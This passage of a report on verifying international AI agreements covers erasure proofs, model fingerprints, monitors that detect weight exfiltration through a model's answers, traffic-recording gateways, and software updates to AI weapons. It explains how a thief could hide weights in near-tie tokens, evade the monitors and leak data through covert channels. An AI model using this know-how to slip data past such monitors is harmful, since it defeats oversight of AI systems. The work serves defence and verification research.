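A dishonest device could also keep the old file, pass the random data to a second machine, and fetch each piece when the checker asks for it. Most designers have therefore assumed that the device is cut off from all others during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols and proves them secure even when the device has outside help, as long as its connection to the helper is relatively slow.

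A proof that a drive no longer holds the weights covers only that drive at the time of the test. The owner could have copied the weights to another drive the evening before. To show that no copy exists, inspectors would have to test every storage device that the weights could have reached since training, including devices they don't know about.

The exception is a model that has never left a closed site. Harack and colleagues describe "model location control", in which every copy is kept in a few places that either have no outside connection or have a monitored boundary that lets the owner demonstrate their security. If this control began before training and never lapsed, erasing every device inside would erase every copy. Proof that no copies remain would be only as reliable as the record of the boundary, and the method cannot cover a model that its owner trained before inspectors arrived.

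Erasure is less useful for servers going into declared storage. It would ensure they don't contain a model ready to run, but an owner with a copy elsewhere could reload the model onto 100,000 chips in about three hours.

### Training runs and the people with access

The best time to control weights is during the training run that creates them, because large runs use chips on the scale that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* aims to cover. When a monitored run ends, inspectors could record a fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from all its weights. Harack and colleagues suggest using fingerprints to check that the deployed model is the one that passed its tests.

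Fingerprints are better at confirming an approved model than at recognizing a forbidden one. The usual kind of fingerprint changes completely if a single weight changes. A violator could therefore avoid a match by changing the weights slightly, which takes almost no effort, or by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further for a new purpose).

Copying weights may also take very few people, which leaves fewer who might reveal the hidden copy. If each person has a 1% chance per year of revealing the secret, the illustrative figure used earlier, a secret that three people know has about a 9% chance of coming out within three years, compared with 78% for a secret that 50 people know.

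*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes large rewards for informants, modeled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would probably matter more to someone exposing a government.

A company can also limit who may read the weights and require two people to approve every transfer. These controls make theft harder, but an owner who wants a hidden copy can order both people to approve the transfer.

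### Theft through a model's answers

A data center that serves customers can block large file transfers, but it still has to send out answers. Someone who controls its servers could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) tested a way to limit this.

Their method relies on how a model writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total comes next:

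chosen token = the token *i* with the largest (*score*ᵢ + *noise*ᵢ)

The random numbers used to pick tokens all come from a starting number called a seed, so a checker with the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token should have come next. A thief who chooses tokens to carry a hidden message will sometimes have to choose a token other than the one the checker expects.

Honest servers sometimes produce a different token when they rerun the same prompt. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Rinberg and colleagues found that for about 2% of tokens, an honest server could have chosen a different one because of these errors. A careful thief can hide data in those choices.

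In this system, a secure log records every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server checks a random sample. Because each answer already exists, the server can check all of the answer's tokens in one pass, which uses the chips three to five times more efficiently than generating them did.

The experiment used four models of up to 30 billion weights and 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information any thief could send. When the check would accept any of *k* tokens at a given point in an answer, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is one bit for two tokens and zero for a single token.

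For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry. If a data center sent out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model under this limit would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The one-day estimate assumes that a thief can send any of about 152,000 tokens at every step, or 17 bits per token. The result would be gibberish, which a simple filter would catch. The check reduces 17 bits to about 0.09, but a thief who already had to write readable text would start from a much lower rate, so the check would reduce it by less.

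The rate of false alarms is also unclear. Rinberg and colleagues put it below 0.01 (1%) in their summary but at 0.01% later on, a hundredfold difference. Even at 0.01% per token, about 5% of legitimate 500-token answers would contain a false alarm if the errors were independent. Operators would need a way to combine many weak signals, and Rinberg and colleagues leave each operator to design one.

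Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose one. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. Honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average, while a steady excess of mismatches makes it grow quickly. The full monitor averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different severity, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs, provided that the prompts, model and software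 stay like those used to set *q*.

The monitor was tested on four models, using simulated streams of 250 answers. When the thief didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every stolen stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and it never raised a false alarm. The 2025 method, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, missed all of these thefts and raised a false alarm in every honest stream.

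A thief who knows the seed can send data only at near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur, but this limits how much they can send. The monitor caught every such theft from Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. It caught none from Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest copies of that model produce mismatches more often, which makes theft harder to distinguish.

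How fast a thief could steal a model at 0.03 bits per token depends on how much text the data center sends out. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 140 terabytes of text a day. A one-terabyte model could leak from this cluster in under three days at 0.1 bits per token, and in about eight days at 0.03. Rinberg and colleagues estimate more than 200 days because they assume far less traffic. An agreement that relied on such checks would therefore also have to limit the total amount of text.

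The eight-day estimate assumes the theft stays undetected throughout. The tests ended after 250 answers, but such a cluster would produce far more than that every second. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also set *q* from only 125 honest answers, so a larger sample might make the monitor more sensitive. The evidence is narrow because all the models were small by current standards and Keri Warr of the AI company Anthropic worked on both studies.

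Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log and the checking server are honest, that the thief can't predict which answers will be checked, and that no data leaves by another route, such as a stolen drive. A company worried about hackers can try to meet these conditions. But a company that is itself the suspect controls the log, the checking server and whether drives can leave the building.

### Recording everything that leaves

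Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for a data center whose owner and inspectors distrust each other. Every line between the data center and the outside world passes through it. The gateway computes a short code, called a hash, from each block of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the traffic. Inspectors can later pick any hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation. The owner can't substitute other data, because its hash wouldn't match.

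Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied, because splitters in the optical fiber give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends to check. The gateway also removes places where the owner could hide a message. It overwrites the free fields in each packet's header with random values that both sides helped generate, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so their timing carries little information.

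Inspectors could check a random sample of the records. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Storage is also affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of traffic from 100,000 chips would fill at most 1,260 petabytes, on drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, and better data handling could greatly reduce the storage cost.

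An owner could still leak information by faking hardware failures and choosing the moment at which each answer breaks off. At normal failure rates, this would carry about 1,000 bits a day, which is enough for a password, but a terabyte would take about 20 million years. The more serious leak is through the answers themselves, which could carry up to 40 million bits a second for the cluster of 200,000 chips. Cankaya and colleagues hope to close this leak by making servers fully reproducible, so that the same input on the same hardware always gives exactly the same output and any mismatch is suspicious. They report that DeepSeek has released software that does this, supposedly with little loss of speed.

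These figures are estimates because nobody has built the complete gateway. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, so inspectors would have to watch the building for radio signals, signals sent through the power lines, and people carrying drives.

Incoming traffic is another gap, and it may matter more for pre-staging because a party with stored weights has to get them into a data center before using them. Cankaya and colleagues do not restrict hidden messages in incoming data, since customers may send almost anything. The gateway would record a model disguised as customers' uploads, but inspectors might not know which records to examine. They would also have no record of anything that entered or left before the gateway was working.

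### Whether weights matter without chips

Model weights can't be used until someone loads them onto chips. For mass deployment, an agreement can therefore largely rely on controlling the chips and ignore the files. Running thousands of copies of a trillion-weight model takes tens of thousands of chips, which inspectors have some chance of finding.

The argument is weaker for small models. A model with 30 billion weights at one byte each takes up 30 gigabytes, so it fits easily on a single H100. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that some smaller models can run on consumer hardware, which no chip register would cover. Its author knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

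Even a few copies of a large model can be dangerous, and each copy needs only two servers. Harack and colleagues warn that even a small amount of use might help create a biological or cyber weapon. Rules that apply only to clusters of thousands of chips would not cover so few servers.

An owner with hidden weights could switch models overnight in a declared data center. Checking the logged answers might reveal the switch. Rinberg and colleagues describe a related test that can distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself within 300 tokens, so a different model should be easy to spot if its answers are logged. But a government using the model for weapons research could keep the answers out of the log by having its own scientists read them inside the building.

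Harack and colleagues note that checking at a separate facility protects secrets well but takes longer, so forbidden use could continue for a while before inspectors noticed.

A small hidden project inside a large site is hardest to detect. Sixteen chips are 0.016% of a site with 100,000, and power measurements are far too imprecise to reveal that difference. If the owner disguised the project's results as ordinary answers and these made up 0.016% of the records, inspectors would need about 20,000 random checks for a 96% chance of finding one. If the results never entered the records, checking the records could not find them.

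Harack and colleagues propose hardware that could prove which models a chip has ever loaded, or prevent the chip from running unapproved models. Hidden weights would be useless on chips with this hardware, but could still run on older or undeclared chips.

### Weights that anyone can download

Developers have published the weights of many models, including all those in the two theft experiments. Once weights are published, nobody can take them back. A ban on possessing them would make everyone who had downloaded them a violator, and erasure proofs could not establish who had deleted every copy.

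Published weights also make hidden ones harder to detect. When thousands of companies keep large model files on their own servers, finding such a file is no reason for suspicion. Inspectors would have to compare it with the published version, and many legitimate files would differ because their owners had fine-tuned the models.

A forbidden model also need not exist when an agreement begins, because a party could later fine-tune a legal model to add a forbidden ability, using few chips. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once weights have spread widely.

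One option is a strict rule under which governments would control every copy of a regulated model and regulated chips would not run unknown models. The rule would be easy to understand and defend, but it is probably impractical when so many people use open models. Another option is to publish only models that resist fine-tuning. Early experiments have had some success, but users couldn't correct such a model's faults. Testers also use fine-tuning to reveal a model's hidden abilities, so this resistance could help a developer conceal them.

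A ban on possession could still work for models that are clearly more capable than any published model. A hidden model no better than a published one gives its owner little advantage, so each new release would reduce the number of models worth banning. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore includes measures to stop models that can do AI research from spreading, though it describes this as more prevention than verification.

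### Models already loaded in weapons

A drone can leave the factory with a chip, a model and sensors already on board, so its owner can use the model without a data center and without first installing anything. Suppose an agreement allows drones to follow a target but requires a human to give the order to fire. A drone could comply with this rule during every inspection until a software update let the model fire without a human order. If the model were already in memory, the update might only have to change a setting, and a whole fleet could receive it within minutes.

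Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. An erasure proof wouldn't solve it, because the proof would show only that a drone's memory was clean on the day of the test. They consider four things an owner might try to prove instead.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't control certain functions, such as firing | Inspection of the hardware | A remote computer could give the order instead |
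| The device is too weak for full autonomy | Inspection of its processor, memory and power supply | The inspection reveals the weapon's design |
| The installed model is an approved one | A fingerprint reported by the device, or a chip that runs only licensed models | The necessary hardware is still speculative |
| The owner used the weapon within the rules | Protected logs for later review | Reviewers learn about military operations, perhaps years afterwards |

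In 2025, Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" and expected it to be only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They were much more optimistic about computation in data centers. The difference is largely political, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy develop countermeasures. This makes the conflict between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe especially sharp. Methods that reveal only whether a weapon complies may be possible in theory, but nobody has developed them.

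The technical remedies also have military drawbacks. Permanently locking one model to one device would block forbidden updates, but it would also block all legitimate ones, and armed forces update their software often. Logging is a less speculative remedy. A weapon could send out hashes of its records as it operated, and its owner could reveal the records after the war. That might discourage some misuse, but it would give no warning.

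A limit on processors most resembles the launcher counts in earlier treaties. A software update can't add memory or computing power to a drone, so the limit would still hold after changes that inspectors never saw, although better software might get more out of the same processor. Verification would require a state to let a rival's inspectors, or a neutral party, open up its drones.
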